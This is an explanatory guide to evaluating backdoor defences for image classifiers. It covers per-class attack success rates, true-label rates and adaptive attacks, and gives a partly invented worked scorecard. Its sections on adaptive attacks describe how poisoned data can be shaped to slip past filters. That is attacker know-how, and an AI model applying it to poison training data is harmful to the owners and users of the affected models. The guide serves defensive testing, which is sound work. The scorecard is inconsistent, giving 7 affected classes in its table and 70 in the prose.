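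A stricter test uses different attacks, as well as different datasets, for tuning and testing. For example, the developer could tune on CIFAR-100 with a One-to-N attack and an all-to-10 attack, both using patches, then test on universal backdoors on ImageNet-1K, invisible triggers and all-to-100 attacks. The developer should fix the settings, and ideally publish them, before anyone trains the test models. If a setting has to change with the number of classes or images, the developer must also fix the rule for changing it in advance.

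### Measuring attack success for each class

The tester should calculate each target class's ASR without the test images that already belong to that class. On CIFAR-10, these images make up a tenth of the test set, so including them would give even a clean model an ASR of about 10%. Alex and colleagues exclude them, but Lin and colleagues' formula doesn't. If they applied it literally, their 23.3% on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an ASR of about 15% without those images. On ImageNet-1K, including them changes the ASR by at most 0.1 points.

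The test should also use triggers at full strength. An attacker has to keep the poison inconspicuous in the training data, but may use a more noticeable trigger once the model is in use. Alex and colleagues doubled the strength of their blended triggers when they measured ASR.

A mean ASR over all classes can hide large differences between them. The first row of the table shows the ASR that Schneider and colleagues measured across the classes of ImageNet-1K with 2,000 poisoned images. The other two rows are invented. Defence A fully protects 900 of the 1,000 classes and leaves the other 100 at 95%, while defence B leaves every class at 9.5%, so both have a mean of 9.5%.

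| | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest | Classes above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal backdoor, no defence | 81.0% | 98.0% | 0% | 100% | not published |
| Defence A | 9.5% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 100 |
| Defence B | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 0 |

Both defences have a mean ASR of 9.5%. An attacker who would accept any of the 100 unprotected classes succeeds almost every time against defence A, while an attacker facing defence B needs between ten and eleven attempts on average, whichever class he wants. The median ASR makes defence A look perfect, so the tester also has to report the highest ASR of any class.

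Even together, the mean, median, lowest and highest values don't show how many classes the attack failed on. In the first row, at least half the classes have an ASR of 98% or more, so the other half must average about 63%. The attack could have failed completely on one class and had middling success on hundreds of others, or it could have failed completely on about 180 classes and almost always worked on the rest. The share of classes above a stated ASR would distinguish the two cases.

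Lin and colleagues do publish such a distribution for their invisible triggers. Of the 1,000 classes, 643 had an ASR of at least 95%, another 171 were between 90% and 95%, and 45 were below 50%. They don't give the poison rate for this distribution, but the counts imply a mean ASR between 86.8% and 93.9%. Of their main results, only the one for 0.62% poison falls in that range.

Some classes resist a strong backdoor even without a defence, so a defence shouldn't get credit for them. To avoid giving that credit, the tester can compare each class's ASR before and after the defence, and report separately the results for classes whose ASR was at least 50% before it. In an all-to-X attack, the tester should break down the results by true class, because the true class determines whether the single trigger works.

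The highest measured ASR among 1,000 classes is also partly due to chance. If every class has a true ASR of 5% and the tester tries each trigger on 100 images, the worst class will typically have a measured ASR of about 13%. The tester can correct for this by measuring the worst classes again with new images. Trying all 1,000 triggers on all 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images would take 50 million classifications, about as much computation as 13 epochs of training, so a sample is usually more practical.

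### True labels and clean accuracy

A defence can lower ASR without making the model classify triggered images correctly. If a lorry with the "beagle" trigger was classified as "beagle" and is now classified as "toaster", ASR has fallen but the label is still wrong. The tester should measure how often the model gives triggered images their true label and compare this with its clean accuracy. For Schneider and colleagues' ImageNet-1K model, a perfect defence would raise this rate to about 69%, the model's clean accuracy.

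Clean accuracy should also be reported by class, but ImageNet-1K has only 50 validation images for each. At an accuracy of 69%, the standard error for one class is 6.5 points, so a drop of a few points in a single class may be due to chance. A better measure is the average loss across the 10% of classes that lose the most accuracy. The tester should pick those classes using half of the validation images and measure their loss on the other half. Using the same images for both would overstate the loss, because some classes would be picked only because their accuracy fell by chance.

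### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Koh and colleagues provide the clearest case for testing against one. They studied five filters that remove unusual training data, including filters based on distance from the class average, training loss and distance to the nearest neighbours. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, so a developer who tested only those attacks would have concluded that the filters worked.

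Koh and colleagues then designed three attacks to get past the defences. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and the error of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, with the defences in place. One technique was to put poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal. Another was to search for the most harmful examples among those that the defences would accept. They conclude that testing only against basic attacks "might give a false sense of security".

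Their experiments used linear classifiers, mostly with two classes, and the attacks raised the overall error without using a trigger. The poison rate was almost 20 times the 0.16% of a universal backdoor. Schneider and colleagues cite the journal version of the paper as showing that no detector has proved effective against any trigger, a claim that goes well beyond these experiments. The paper is good evidence that a weak defence can look strong against ordinary attacks, but it can't be used to predict how much less effective any particular backdoor defence would be against an adaptive attack.

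An adaptive attack that uses a multi-class backdoor should start from the defence's assumptions, for example that poisoned images have unusual losses, that triggers are small or that most classes are clean. The attacker then looks for poison that breaks the assumption without exceeding the same poison rate. Koh and colleagues let their attacker know the training procedure, the clean data and even the test set. Few real attackers know that much, but a defence that works only while it is secret may fail once someone publishes it.

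Someone other than the developer should design the attack, with at least as many training runs as the developer used to tune the defence. The attack must also work on an undefended model, because otherwise its failure is not evidence that the defence works. Testers should also record partial success. For example, if the attacker needs five times as much poisoned data to reach the same attack success rate, the defence has made the attack harder but not impossible.

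### How results go wrong

Four faults are common enough to check for in any paper on a defence:

| Fault | How to recognise it |
|---|---|
| The attack was already weak | ASR without the defence is low or missing |
| Detection is presented as removal | There is a detection score, but no ASR for a repaired model |
| The developer tuned on a single-target attack | The settings come from an earlier study, or all the tuning attacks have one target |
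| A few targets among many classes count as a many-class test | The paper gives the number of classes but not the number of different targets |

A weak attack can distort an average even when the full results are available. For example, the single-pixel attack of Alex and colleagues hardly worked on its own on GTSRB, but they included it in BaDLoss's average ASR of 32.7% against separate attacks. Without it, the average is 39.2%. Schneider and colleagues avoided this problem by testing defences only on backdoors with an ASR above 5%, though a higher minimum, such as 50%, would be safer.

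AUC can make a detector look more useful than it is, because it measures how well the detector ranks triggered images above clean ones, not how well the chosen cutoff separates them. Against Lin and colleagues' triggers at a poison rate of 0.39%, IBD-PSC had an AUC of 0.75, which suggests a moderately useful detector, but its F1 score was only 0.05. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged images that really have a trigger and the share of triggered images that the detector flags, so at least one of those shares was 5% or less.

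Tuning on one target can also make a defence look worse than it is. This may have happened to some of the repair methods Schneider and colleagues tested.

BaDLoss's test on ImageNet-1K has the last fault in the table, since it had at most five targets. Even with so few, the mean ASR of 15.6% did not reflect the large differences between attacks. Two of the five attacks fell to 0.05%, while the stripe attack still worked 46.0% of the time and the random-noise attack 29.5%.

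### A worked scorecard

Suppose a company offers a filter that searches all the classes of ImageNet-1K together, deletes suspicious images and retrains the model. Before the test, the two sides agree on 1,000 trusted images, three training runs and a maximum loss of clean accuracy of two points overall and five points in the worst-affected tenth of classes. The filter passes if fewer than 1% of classes still have an ASR above 10% after retraining. An attack counts only if its mean ASR is at least 50% without the defence.

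The table shows the results in per cent. The first four ASR values before the defence are the published ones, and all other figures are invented. "True label" is the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly after the defence.

| Attack and poisoned images | Mean ASR before | Mean after | Median after | Highest class | Classes above 10% | True label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
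| Universal, visible grid, 2,000 | 80.1 | 1.5 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 66 | Pass |
| Universal, blended, 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 65 | Not counted |
| Universal, invisible, 8,000 | 93.8 | 6.1 | 0 | 97 | 7 | 62 | Fail |
| Unrelated patches, 8,000 | 100 | 71 | 100 | 100 | 71 | 19 | Fail |
| All-to-100, 64,000 | 78 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 64 | Pass |
| Adaptive, visible grid, 8,000 | 85 | 41 | 38 | 96 | 80 | 38 | Fail |

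The filter used 500 trusted images and two training runs, both within the limits. Overall clean accuracy fell from 68.9% to 67.4%, which is also acceptable. But accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of classes fell by nine points, so the filter fails on that measure.

The company could truthfully advertise that its filter reduces mean ASR from 63% to 3% across four attacks on a thousand classes. That mean would leave out the unrelated patches and the adaptive attack, but include the blended attack that never worked. It would also not show the 70 classes in which invisible triggers still succeed.

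The failure on unrelated patches suggests that the filter depends on elements shared between triggers. An attacker who can poison 8,000 images could get past it without knowing that it exists. The results support a much narrower claim: the filter stops one all-to-100 attack and a universal backdoor with visible triggers and 2,000 poisoned images, if the attacker has not planned for the filter and the owner can accept serious losses in about 100 classes.
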